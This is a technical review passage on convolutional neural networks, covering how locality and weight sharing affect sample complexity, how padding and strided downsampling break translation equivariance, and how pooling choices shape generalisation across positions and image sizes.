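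A fully connected network of polynomial size fails on the hardest such task, reporting whether the number of −1s in the run is odd or even. If the initial weights have no preferred order, a run of 7 consecutive bits is no easier for the network than any other choice of 7 bits. There are about 16 billion ways to choose 7 bits from 100, and each defines a different parity function. These functions are uncorrelated with each other, so the initial gradient can correlate only slightly with almost all of them, and gradient descent stalls at the start. Extra examples would not help, because the calculation already uses the gradient averaged over all possible inputs. This gap is therefore in computation, unlike the gaps in example counts above.

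Their experiments used rows of n handwritten digits, and the label was the parity of the three digits in the middle. Convolutional and locally connected networks with filters three digits wide did well at every length they tried, but the fully connected network was no better than chance by n = 19. The locally connected network clearly beat the convolutional one, as one would expect when the relevant digits never move. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

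Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that locality is the main reason convolutional networks succeed. Their theorem is good evidence that locality alone can give an advantage, but weak evidence about the relative importance of weight sharing, because the task has no structure that sharing could exploit.

Locality also dominates in a different kind of theory, which asks how fast the error falls as the training set grows. For many methods the error is roughly proportional to N^(−β), where N is the number of examples and β is called the learning-curve exponent. With inputs of dimension d and no helpful structure, β is around 1/d, so high-dimensional tasks are practically hopeless. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, considered targets that are sums of contributions from small patches. Their learners were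 kernel methods, which describe very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. They found that

β = α/s,

where s is the learner's filter size and α measures how smooth the target is. The input dimension drops out, and the exponent is the same with and without weight sharing.

For example, α = 3 for targets generated by very wide random networks with the ReLU nonlinearity. Halving the error then takes twice as many examples with a filter size of s = 3, 16 times as many with s = 12, and about 1,000 times as many with s = 30. A fully connected learner has a filter as large as the input, so on 300 inputs it would need 2^100 times as many. This increase depends on the learner's filter size even if the target's patches are smaller, provided that the filter covers them.

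The formula's derivation relies partly on non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but Favero and colleagues confirmed the formula numerically and proved a similar result for a regularised learner under an extra assumption about the data. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), Favero extends the analysis to infinitely wide deep convolutional networks, which can adapt to the spatial scale of a local target.

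This does not contradict Lahoti and colleagues. If a locally connected learner needs ten times as many examples as a convolutional one at every level of error, their learning curves have the same exponent, because a constant factor does not change it. A tenfold saving still matters a great deal to anyone who has to collect the data.

### Sharing without pooling, and sharing without equivariance

In one idealised setting, weight sharing has no benefit. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) replaces gradient descent with Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and reweights it according to how well each setting fits the data. In the limit of infinitely many channels, a convolutional network without pooling makes the same predictions as a locally connected one.

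As in Perin and Deny's theory, the predictions depend on the inputs only through a similarity measure. Without pooling, this measure compares the features of two images at the same position. Weight sharing would affect only comparisons between different positions, such as position 5 in one image and position 9 in the other. These average out to zero because the dense output layer has independent random weights for each position. Averaging the feature map over all positions restores these comparisons, so the architectures with and without weight sharing then differ.

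Finite networks trained by gradient descent behave differently from infinite Bayesian ones. Novak and colleagues compared eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and found that fully connected networks did worst and locally connected ones did better. Without pooling, weight sharing significantly improved the trained networks but made no difference to the infinite Bayesian ones. Sharing with pooling gave the best results in both settings. So the theorem describes a limit that ordinary training does not reach, at least for these networks. It is still a useful warning that, in theories that treat networks as infinitely wide, conclusions about sharing can depend on whether the output stage uses pooling.

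Generalisation bounds that limit the gap between training and test error by some measure of the size of the weights also don't capture the benefit of weight sharing. In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019) derived one such bound for convolutional networks and one for locally connected networks, and the two were the same up to logarithmic factors. They also replaced half of the images in a CIFAR-10 sample with shifted copies of the other half, which makes the task easier for a convolutional network. The gap between training and test error shrank, even at equal values of the complexity measure. Such bounds typically hold for any distribution of data, so they can't account for a symmetry in the data.

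*On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) uses the same general type of analysis, and it too gives equal bounds to rather different designs. If a convolutional layer's filter covers the entire input, the weights in each row of its weight matrix can be put in an arbitrary order, different for every row, without changing the bound. The reordered layer still shares its weights but no longer commutes with shifts. Not every sharing scheme has the same bound as the convolutional layer, but it is enough that, within each output, the input patterns that go with different weights are perpendicular and have length 1.

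I don't think equal upper bounds show that scrambled sharing works as well in practice, because the actual errors can still be very different. Scrambled sharing also loses the guarantee at untrained positions. Behboodi and Cesa note that equivariance helps when the task has the matching symmetry, and their bound requires no assumptions about the data.

Locality tightens the bound by multiplying its main term by √(O/n), where n is the number of positions and O is the largest number of filter windows that contain any one input. For a filter of width 3 on 300 positions, this factor is √(3/300) = 0.1. The main term is also proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples, so without locality the same reduction would take 100 times as many examples.

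### Exact learning curves, and positions that resemble each other

Bounds don't describe what happens during training, which Mori and Weber worked out exactly for a small model. A convolutional "teacher" network with one filter generates the labels, and "student" networks learn to imitate it by gradient descent, using each example once. Each input has P positions with D Gaussian features each, and the equations become exact as D grows while P stays fixed. The convolutional and locally connected students use the same windows and sum their responses over all positions.

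If the positions are statistically independent, the locally connected student goes through exactly the same sequence of errors as the convolutional one, but takes P times as many steps. Each example corrects the shared filter using all P positions, but corrects each separate filter using only that filter's own position. The errors still match when the learning rate is large enough for the randomness of individual examples to matter. Simulations with D = 1,000 and P = 4 already follow the theory closely.

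They studied locality by giving the convolutional student a larger filter than the teacher's. Students with the right filter size needed order D examples, while those with an oversized filter needed order D log D, according to numerical solutions of the equations. Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. The student can place the teacher's weights in the left, middle or right slot of its filter, and all three give the same output. Early in training it moves equally towards the left and right solutions, and its error stops falling. It has to favour one side to get off this plateau, and only a small accidental imbalance in the starting weights, of order 1/√D, distinguishes the sides. The imbalance grows exponentially, so the time to escape grows with log D. This penalty is mild, since log D only doubles when the number of features goes from a thousand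 to a million.

The result changes when the positions are correlated, as they are in natural images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Mori and Weber gave every pair of positions the same correlation c. At c = 0.5, with four positions and the same learning rate for both students, the locally connected student learned in fewer steps than the convolutional one.

The locally connected student also ended up with a lower error than the convolutional one when the labels were noisy. Noisy labels keep the weights fluctuating around the right solution, which leaves a permanent error proportional to the learning rate. In the locally connected student, the fluctuations are independent at each position, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. The convolutional student uses one filter everywhere, so correlated inputs produce correlated errors, which add up. The paper's formulas imply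 that with six positions, c = 0.5 and a teacher of standard size, the convolutional student's remaining error is about 3.2 times as large. At c = 0 the two errors are equal.

Comparing the students at equal learning rates is unfair, however, because anyone training these networks would tune the rate. When Mori and Weber gave each student the best constant rate for the available training time, the locally connected student did better only for short training and strong correlations, while the convolutional student did better for long training. The convolutional student's best rate is lower whenever the positions are correlated, which compensates for the errors that add up. Early in training, the locally connected student does better above a threshold correlation that grows in proportion to the training time.

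This is the best evidence so far on correlated positions, but the model is a poor match for photographs, where correlations fade with distance. It also has only one filter, Gaussian inputs and a convolutional teacher. It does show that the P-fold saving depends on independent positions. Lahoti and colleagues also assume that noise is independent from patch to patch, so their factors of k may not carry over to images. The lower bounds for fully connected networks also apply only to particular data, and on other data such networks can develop local filters through training alone.

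### Same distribution, same length

These sample-complexity results all assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. In the task with k patches, the signal appears in each patch in about one training example out of k. If it appeared in only five of the ten patches during training, the count of kd examples would no longer apply to the locally connected network, because its other five filters would receive only noise, however many examples there were. The convolutional network would still learn the pattern, by the argument about untrained positions, but this follows from equivariance, not from the sample-complexity bound.

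The bound k+d also assumes a fixed input length. For 20 patches of 20 numbers it gives 40 examples, but only for a convolutional network trained and tested on 20 patches. It does not apply to a network trained on 10 patches and then run on 20, or on 1,000. The network adds up the responses from all the patches, so noise from the extra ones could swamp the signal, much as the extra positions caused errors in the summing network on a row of 16 numbers.

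## How borders and downsampling break translation equivariance

Real image networks do not meet the conditions of the proof that convolutions commute with shifts, because photographs do not wrap around and most networks contain layers that skip positions to save computation. At a border, some of the filter's responses fall outside the output and are lost, so the result depends on how close a pattern lies to the edge. Skipping positions breaks equivariance because a small shift of the input changes which values the layer keeps.

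### Four treatments of the border

Suppose a filter with weights a, b and c slides along eight inputs, x(0) to x(7), and the output at position i is a·x(i−1) + b·x(i) + c·x(i+1). At position 0 the filter needs x(−1), which does not exist. There are four common ways to handle this:

- Valid convolution computes only the outputs whose windows lie entirely inside the input.
- Same convolution centres the filter on each input in turn and usually fills in the missing values with zeros.
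- Full convolution adds enough zeros for every weight to meet every input, which makes the output longer than the input.
- Circular convolution wraps the input around, as in the proof.

| Convolution | Outputs from 8 inputs | Times the filter uses each input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| Same, zero padding | 8 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Full | 10 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
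| Circular | 8 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, derived these counts for any filter width. They concluded that valid convolution and zero-padded same convolution let a network detect absolute position, but full and circular convolution do not.

The uneven counts matter because the layer never multiplies certain inputs by certain weights. In same convolution, it never multiplies x(0) by c, since that product would belong to an output at position −1, which doesn't exist. If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the layer copies each number one place to the left. A 1 at position 7 moves to position 6, but a 1 at position 0 disappears. The maximum over all positions is then 1 when the pattern is at the right-hand end and 0 when it is at the left-hand end, even though every position shares the same weights and taking a maximum ignores position.

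Kayhan and van Gemert demonstrated the border effect with a one-layer network that had a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling (the maximum over all positions). The network had to report whether an image patch was in the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The patch was the same in both cases, so a translation-invariant network could only guess, but this network got every image right.

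A single 5 by 5 filter can push content out of the image only if it lies within two pixels of the edge, but stacked layers reach much further. One experiment measured how far using 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled images. The photographs were shrunk to 56 pixels and placed in the top-left or bottom-right of a black square, which was then surrounded by a black border of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, could still tell which corner held the photograph when the border was 128 pixels wide. ImageNet networks usually take images 224 pixels wide, in which no pixel is more than 112 from an edge, so the edges can affect the whole picture. A network with a receptive field of only 33 pixels failed when the photograph was far from the edge.

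They also froze the convolutional weights and trained only the final classifier. With weights from ordinary ImageNet training, the classifier could detect position further from the border than it could with random weights. Training on object recognition had therefore strengthened the border signal, even though position was not a training target.

### The red and green blocks

A network that can detect position might still not use it when the task does not need it. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with small red and green blocks on black 32 by 32 pixel images. The task was to classify whether the red block was to the left of the green one. In training, the red-left pairs were always near the top and the green-left pairs near the bottom, so a network could get the right answer from height alone. One test set kept this arrangement and the other swapped it. All the networks had four convolutional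 layers and global max pooling.

| Convolution | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The networks with valid padding and zero-filled same padding relied almost entirely on height. Circular padding removed that cue but made the task harder, because with wrap-around a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right.

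On this evidence they recommended full convolution. It needs only a larger padding setting in simple networks, but it made ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, 15% slower to train. On real images, full convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images per ImageNet category, but the two kinds of convolution did about equally well with the full training set. This fits the usual pattern, in which an inductive bias helps most when data are scarce.

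Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, found a flaw in the red and green test. A black pixel has the value zero, so zero padding continued the black background perfectly. When they repeated the test on a grey background, full convolution with zero padding lost its advantage:

| Convolution | Swapped arrangement, black background | Swapped arrangement, grey background |
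| --- | --- | --- |
| Same, zero padding | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.2% | 4.8% |
| Same, circular padding | 80.3% | 72.8% |
| Full, circular padding | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Full, replicate padding | 93.7% | 95.0% |

Replicate padding repeats the nearest border pixel, so it continues a plain background of any colour. Full convolution uses every pixel equally often, but that is not enough to hide the border. The padding values must also continue the background, and no simple rule achieves that for a photograph. Lin and colleagues stress that they are criticising the test and that full convolution may still make networks more translation invariant. The gains on ImageNet do not depend on a black background.

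They also moved both blocks gradually down the image and counted how often a network changed its answer. Every network changed its answer on a sizeable share of the paths, including 26% to 34% for those with circular padding in same convolution. Lin and colleagues attribute this to receptive fields that cover the whole image. For the circular networks, which have no border to detect, a likelier cause is that three of the four layers move their filters two pixels at a time and so skip positions.

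### Where trained networks store position

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, tested whether networks trained for ordinary tasks encode position. They froze a network and trained a small read-out module on its feature maps to produce a fixed pattern, such as brightness rising from left to right. The target was the same for every image, so image content could not help predict it. For the 152-layer ResNet, the correlation between the output and the target was 0.93 on photographs and 0.99 on plain black images. The read-out module alone reached only 0.01. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. In VGG-16, the correlation was 0.10 for the first block and 0.66 for the deepest, as one would expect if the border signal spreads inwards layer by layer.

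They also ranked the types of padding and found that zeros gave the strongest position signal. This ranking is weaker evidence, because when Lin and colleagues repeated such read-outs with five networks per setting, the scores varied more between networks than between types of padding.

Their own method avoids training a read-out. They cut images out of 480 large satellite pictures and computed each feature map twice, once with ordinary padding and once with the true surroundings from the larger picture. Averaging the differences over many images leaves a pattern that depends on position but not on content. They divided the size of this pattern by the normal variation in the feature map. For ResNet-50 with zero padding, the ratio rose from 0.09 before training to 0.82 after it. With a padding designed to be hard to detect, which used random values similar to the nearby pixels, it rose from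 0.03 to 0.66. Most of the increase came in the first ten passes through the training data. Training therefore affected the ratio much more than the type of padding did, but this does not prove that the network's final answers depend on the pattern.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, found that the channels still encode position after global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions. Suppose one channel uses the filter that copies everything to the left, and so loses patterns at the left edge. Its average is lower when an object is at that edge. Pooling keeps one average per channel, so the difference reaches the output layer.

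To test this, they placed small photographs on a black grid and trained ResNet-18 to name the grid cell from the pooled features. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. When they shuffled the order of the channel averages before the final layer, accuracy fell to 79% with 9 cells and 21% with 49. When the task was to recognise the object, the same shuffling reduced accuracy only from 82% to 70% on the largest grid. The networks therefore encode position mainly by which channels respond. Because these networks were trained to predict position, the perfect scores show that position information can survive pooling, but not how much of it an ordinary classifier uses.

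The position information that padding provides can be useful. *Position, Padding and Predictions* reports that ResNet-18, trained to recognise small photographs placed anywhere on a white 13 by 13 grid, was right 79.7% of the time with zero padding and 24.9% without padding. The comparison is imperfect because the networks without padding stretched their shrunken feature maps back to size, which itself distorts positions. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) reports a practical case.

 

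One drone planner predicts manoeuvres for each cell of a camera image, and the same output corresponds to a different direction in each cell. Its designers therefore built in an explicit correction for position. Removing the correction made no noticeable difference, which they attribute to the position information that zero padding already supplies.

Border information also shapes what image generators produce. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) models generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, building each part from patches of the training images. With zero padding, the generator builds the corners of a new picture only from corner patches of the training images, and the interior only from interior patches.

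### Position supplied on purpose

Some convolutional models add a learned position embedding, a separate list of trainable numbers for each position, to the input at that position. The same word at positions 3 and 9 then gives the filters different inputs, so the model as a whole is no longer equivariant, although its filters still are.

Learned position embeddings also limit the input length a model can handle. Dessì and Baroni (2019) tested a convolutional sequence model on SCAN, a set of tasks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the length test, training sequences have at most 22 actions and test sequences have 24 to 48. The model scored close to 0%. Its position embeddings stopped at the training length, and one added for position 30 would get no gradient from sequences of at most 22 actions. The filters need no new weights at position 30, but their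 inputs there are unlike any in training. The score therefore does not show whether the convolutional layers alone could have handled the longer sequences.

*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes a related failure in transformer text classifiers. Software often pads short texts to a common length so that it can process them together. If position embeddings are assigned by column in the padded table, extra padding can shift a text onto different embeddings and change the model's input. Each model whose position terms depend only on the distance between words kept the same label in all 29,463 of its comparisons.

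### Max pooling with a stride of 2

Downsampling breaks equivariance even with circular padding. Max pooling with size 2 and stride 2 keeps the larger number in each successive pair, so it turns 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. Shifting the input one place to the right, with wrap-around, gives 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1. The pairs are now (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output is 1 1 1 1, which is not a shift of 0 1 0 1.

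Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses this example and splits the pooling into two steps. The first step is equivariant. It takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair at stride 1, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The second step keeps every other value. The even positions hold 0 1 0 1 and the odd positions hold 1 1 1 1, so shifting the input by one place changes which set is kept.

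The general problem is aliasing. Samples can represent a wave only if there are at least two per cycle. The fastest wave in a sequence alternates between high and low at every position, so a stride of 2 samples it once per cycle, always at the same point, and the wave becomes a constant. The sequence 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 has an average of 0.75 and contains an alternating wave that is −0.25 at even positions and +0.25 at odd ones. Keeping only the even positions gives an average of 0.5, and keeping only the odd ones gives 1.

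A strided layer is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of its stride, and each further layer with stride 2 doubles the required step. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of InceptionResNetV2, an image network that downsamples by a total factor of 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 3,600 possible two-dimensional shifts.

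### One-pixel shifts in large networks

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, a change people cannot see, and counted how often a network's top prediction changed. When they shifted an ordinary crop window, the predictions of three standard networks changed for 6% to 7% of the photographs. When they instead shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and shifted it there, the same networks' predictions changed for 18% to 20%. For some other networks and versions, the figure was close to 30%.

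The networks had trained on randomly positioned crops and had learned invariance from them, but only for familiar kinds of image. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the networks' answer for the most typical photographs, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Training on shifted copies rewards the same answer for shifted versions of the training images and does not constrain the network on other images.

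Islam and colleagues strengthened this kind of training by showing the network two crops of each picture and penalising differences between their channel averages. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the share of pictures that kept their predicted label after a shift rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet the gain was under one percentage point. The method relies on training images, so it doesn't guarantee stable predictions on unfamiliar ones.

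The simplest way to guarantee that shifting an image won't change the network's answer is not to downsample. Azulay and Weiss confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with a network that had stride 1 throughout and global pooling at the end. It gave the same answer after every shift, even for images at sizes it had never trained on, and was about as accurate as a version with downsampling. However, every layer has to process the full-size image, which is impractical for large photographs.

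### Blurring before downsampling

Signal engineers prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before sampling it. Zhang applied this to max pooling by inserting a blur between taking the maximum and subsampling. With the weights (1, 2, 1)/4, the sequence 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeated. Keeping the even positions gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, and keeping the odd ones gives 0.75 four times. The two results still differ, but their averages now agree because the blur removes the alternating wave completely, as (1, 2, 1) applied to −1, +1, −1 gives zero.

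On ImageNet, blurring with progressively wider filters made ResNet-50 more likely to give the same answer for two shifted copies of a photograph, by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers increased this likelihood by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards detail.

Blurring is only a partial remedy, because the next nonlinear function can undo its effect. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a blurred spike sampled at stride 2 gives 0 4 4 0, and the same spike shifted by one place gives 1 6 1 0. Both sum to 8. If the next unit subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero, the sequences become 0 0 0 0 and 0 1 0 0. Their sums now differ, so pooling at the end cannot remove the effect of the shift.

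A one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the blurred networks' answers for shrunken photographs on a black background, and up to 20% for the least typical photographs. For typical photographs the blurred networks were nearly invariant, but so were the original ones. Later methods refine the blur. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes filters that adjust their strength to the local content of the feature map to preserve more detail.

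### Letting the signal choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, used a different approach, adaptive polyphase sampling. With stride 2, a layer can keep either the even or the odd positions, and shifting the input by one place swaps the two sets. An ordinary layer always keeps the even set, whereas theirs keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares. For 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, the even set sums to 2 and the odd set to 4, so the layer keeps the odd set, 1 1 1 1. After a shift by one place, those values are in the even set, and the layer keeps that set instead. The output is the same, so a nonlinear function applied afterwards has no differences to amplify.

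With circular padding, a modified ResNet-18 gave the same answer for every CIFAR-10 image when the image was circularly shifted, even before training. The unmodified network did so for 90.9% of images, and its accuracy was two percentage points lower. On ImageNet, the few exceptions occurred in versions that also used blurring, when two sets of samples had equal sums.

They also turned the CIFAR-10 pictures upside down, which none of the networks had seen in training:

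| Remedy in ResNet-18 | Same answer after a shift, normal pictures | Same answer after a shift, upside-down pictures | Accuracy, upside-down pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on shifted copies | 97.8% | 84.9% | 45.0% |
| Blurring | 98.2% | 89.2% | 46.2% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 100% | 100% | 44.8% |

Blurring and training on shifted copies lose much of their effect on unfamiliar images, while adaptive sampling keeps most of its effect. But adaptive sampling is no more accurate on these images, so it gives the same wrong answer at every position for more than half of them.

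The 100% consistency also depends on circular padding. With zero padding and shifts made by cropping, four networks using adaptive sampling without blurring gave the same answer before and after the shift for 92.5% to 95.2% of images, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for the unmodified networks. Cropping replaces some pixels at the edge, and each layer spreads the difference further across the image.

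### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

A moving camera rarely shifts a scene by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, neither the even nor the odd set matches the original samples, so choosing between them no longer helps. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) addressed this in *Alias-Free Convnets* by removing aliasing from every layer, including the nonlinear functions.

Common activation functions have sharp corners or other features that create arbitrarily high frequencies, which no sampling grid is fine enough to represent in full. Squaring a wave only doubles its frequency, since cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ, so one network design replaces the usual activation function with a polynomial of degree 2. Each layer resamples its feature map on a finer grid, applies the polynomial, filters out the highest frequencies and returns to the original grid. The design also uses circular padding,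 an ideal low-pass filter before each downsampling step, and a normalisation step that rescales all positions by the same factor.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) extended the method to a vision transformer. Vision transformers cut an image into patches, usually 16 pixels wide, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. Michaeli and Soudry replaced this step with several smaller, filtered ones and dropped the position embeddings. They also used a form of attention that compares channels instead of positions. Each comparison multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products, so the total stays the same if both channels shift together. Using a polynomial as the nonlinear function made the network much less accurate, so they applied the usual function on a finer grid and accepted a small remaining error.

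Both groups measured how often the answer on ImageNet stayed the same after a circular shift:

| Network | Accuracy | Same answer, whole-pixel shift | Same answer, half-pixel shift | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional), unmodified | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt, adaptive polyphase sampling | 82.1% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 418 hours |
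| XCiT-Small (transformer), unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free convolutional network keeps its guarantee on unfamiliar images because the proof does not depend on the training data. Michaeli and colleagues checked this on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. Even the most harmful fractional shift they found did not lower the alias-free network's accuracy, but it hurt the other two ConvNeXt networks more as the damage became worse. Training the alias-free network takes five to seven times as long, mostly because of the repeated resampling. *UNet-AF* (2026) applies similar changes to U-Nets, which shrink an image and enlarge it again to produce an output image. With these changes, the output should move with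 the input.

The guarantee covers circular shifts with ideal interpolation between pixels. For shifts made by moving a crop, both alias-free networks were more robust than their unmodified versions but were not invariant. No architecture could be, since a crop can cut off part of the object. Circular shifts do occur in practice when a 360-degree camera turns. An object moving across a uniform background, as in many medical scans, also gives the same picture as a circular shift of the whole frame.

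## The output stage and objects at untrained positions

An image classifier must reduce its last feature map to one answer. Even when the convolutional layers shift that map exactly with the input, the answer can depend on where the pattern is, because the output stage may treat positions differently. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, flattens its last feature map into a list of numbers and feeds it to dense layers. ResNet, which won in 2015, averages each channel over all positions and applies a dense layer to the averages.

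### Four output stages on one small feature map

Suppose a filter produces the feature map 0 6 2 0 0 0 0 0, where the 6 and 2 are its response to a pattern near the left end. In training, the pattern appeared only in the left half. A dense layer on this map has learned a weight of 1 for each of the first four positions. The other four weights still have their random starting values, say −0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4.

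If the pattern moves four places to the right, the map becomes 0 0 0 0 0 6 2 0. The dense layer now gives 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 2, down from 8. The table also includes results for a map doubled to 16 positions, with the pattern appearing once or twice.

| Output stage | Original map | Pattern moved | 16 positions, one pattern | 16 positions, two patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense layer | 8 | 2 | cannot run | cannot run |
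| Sum | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Moving the pattern doesn't change the output of any of the three kinds of pooling, but lengthening the map affects them differently. If the network learned at length 8 to detect a pattern whenever the average exceeds 0.7, it will miss a single pattern at length 16, because the extra empty positions lower the average. Sum pooling avoids this, but its output grows with the number of patterns and with any background activity.

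Taking the maximum is more likely to produce a false alarm on a larger map, though it otherwise looks like the safest choice. If each background window has an independent 1% chance of triggering a filter by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8% with 8 windows and 47% with 64.

A dense layer could also ignore position if it gave each channel the same weight at every position. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on locating concepts in a network's internal activity, shows that such a linear readout gives the same result as pooling each channel and then applying one weight per channel. In the example, eight weights of 1 would turn the dense layer into sum pooling. Pooling is in effect weight sharing for the output layer, and training is no more likely to equalise a dense layer's weights than to turn a fully connected network into a convolutional one.

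Separate weights for each position help when an object's location is informative. Kayhan and van Gemert note that versions of LeNet, an early digit-reading network, did better with dense layers than with convolutional layers alone.

Downsampling breaks equivariance, but it can make a network with a dense output stage less sensitive to shifts. If the earlier layers keep one position in four, moving the input by four places moves the final map by only one, so the response may still reach trained weights. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, compared the outputs for CIFAR-10 pictures before and after shifts of up to 10 pixels, using a similarity score that is 1 for outputs in the same proportions. With max pooling over 5 by 5 windows, the score was 0.62 without downsampling and 0.79 with downsampling by a factor of eight. With 2 by 2 windows, downsampling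 did not help (0.63 against 0.61), because neighbouring positions differed too much for one to represent the next.

### Matching the pooling to the question

*Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* gives a rule for choosing between the three kinds of pooling. A quantity that stays the same when the system doubles in size, such as a density, calls for an average, and one that doubles, such as a count, calls for a sum. The paper uses the maximum to detect whether something is present anywhere.

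The researchers tested this on grids of whole numbers from a physics simulation in which certain values must balance at every point. The grids wrapped around at the edges. In the counting task, they broke the balance at pairs of points, and the network had to count the pairs. Training used 8 by 8 grids with either zero or five pairs. The tests covered every count from zero to ten and physical settings absent from training. They searched separately for the best network of each type.

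On held-out grids with the familiar counts of zero or five pairs, the best network with a flattened map had a mean squared error of 0.000026, lower than the 0.000047 of the best stride-1 network with sum pooling. But on the full range of 8 by 8 tests, the flattening network's error was 0.078, about 370 times the pooling network's 0.00021. The pooling network's error was only about 0.001 when the tests included grids of up to 64 by 64. The flattening network could not run on these larger grids.

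In the detection task, networks with max pooling also stayed accurate on grids of up to 64 by 64 after training on 8 by 8. The researchers found that the channels they inspected marked only one of the two ends of each broken pair. One mark was enough for max pooling, but it would have made a count wrong if the count expected two marks per pair.

### Average pooling at another image size

An average seems a reasonable choice for classifying photographs because a photograph's category doesn't scale with its size, but the distribution of the average changes with the number of positions it covers. ResNet-50 produces a final map of 7 by 7 positions from a 224-pixel image and 2 by 2 from a 64-pixel image. If the positions were independent, averages over 4 of them would spread 3.5 times as widely as averages over 49, because the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of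 positions.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, measured how image size changes the channel averages that reach the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels. At 64 pixels, the share of averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels, the averages were less spread out than at 224. The final layer had learned its weights from the distribution at 224 pixels, so the values it received at the other sizes were unfamiliar.

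| Test image width | Final map | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 pixels | 2 × 2 | 29.4% |
| 128 pixels | 4 × 4 | 65.4% |
| 224 pixels (as in training) | 7 × 7 | 77.0% |
| 288 pixels | 9 × 9 | 78.4% |
| 448 pixels | 14 × 14 | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaked above the training size because training used random crops enlarged to a fixed size, so objects looked on average only about 0.8 times as large in testing as in training. Larger test images corrected for that. The poor result at 64 pixels therefore reflects both smaller objects and distorted averages, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

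The results of retraining are better evidence that the averages matter. Touvron and colleagues retrained a network at the new size, changing only the final layer and the normalisation step that rescales each channel just before the pooling. The convolutional filters stayed the same. Retraining at 384 pixels raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0% and returned the averages to nearly the distribution seen in training. A network trained at 128 pixels and then retrained in this way at 224 reached 77.1%, about the same as one trained at 224 throughout.

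### Training an object in one place

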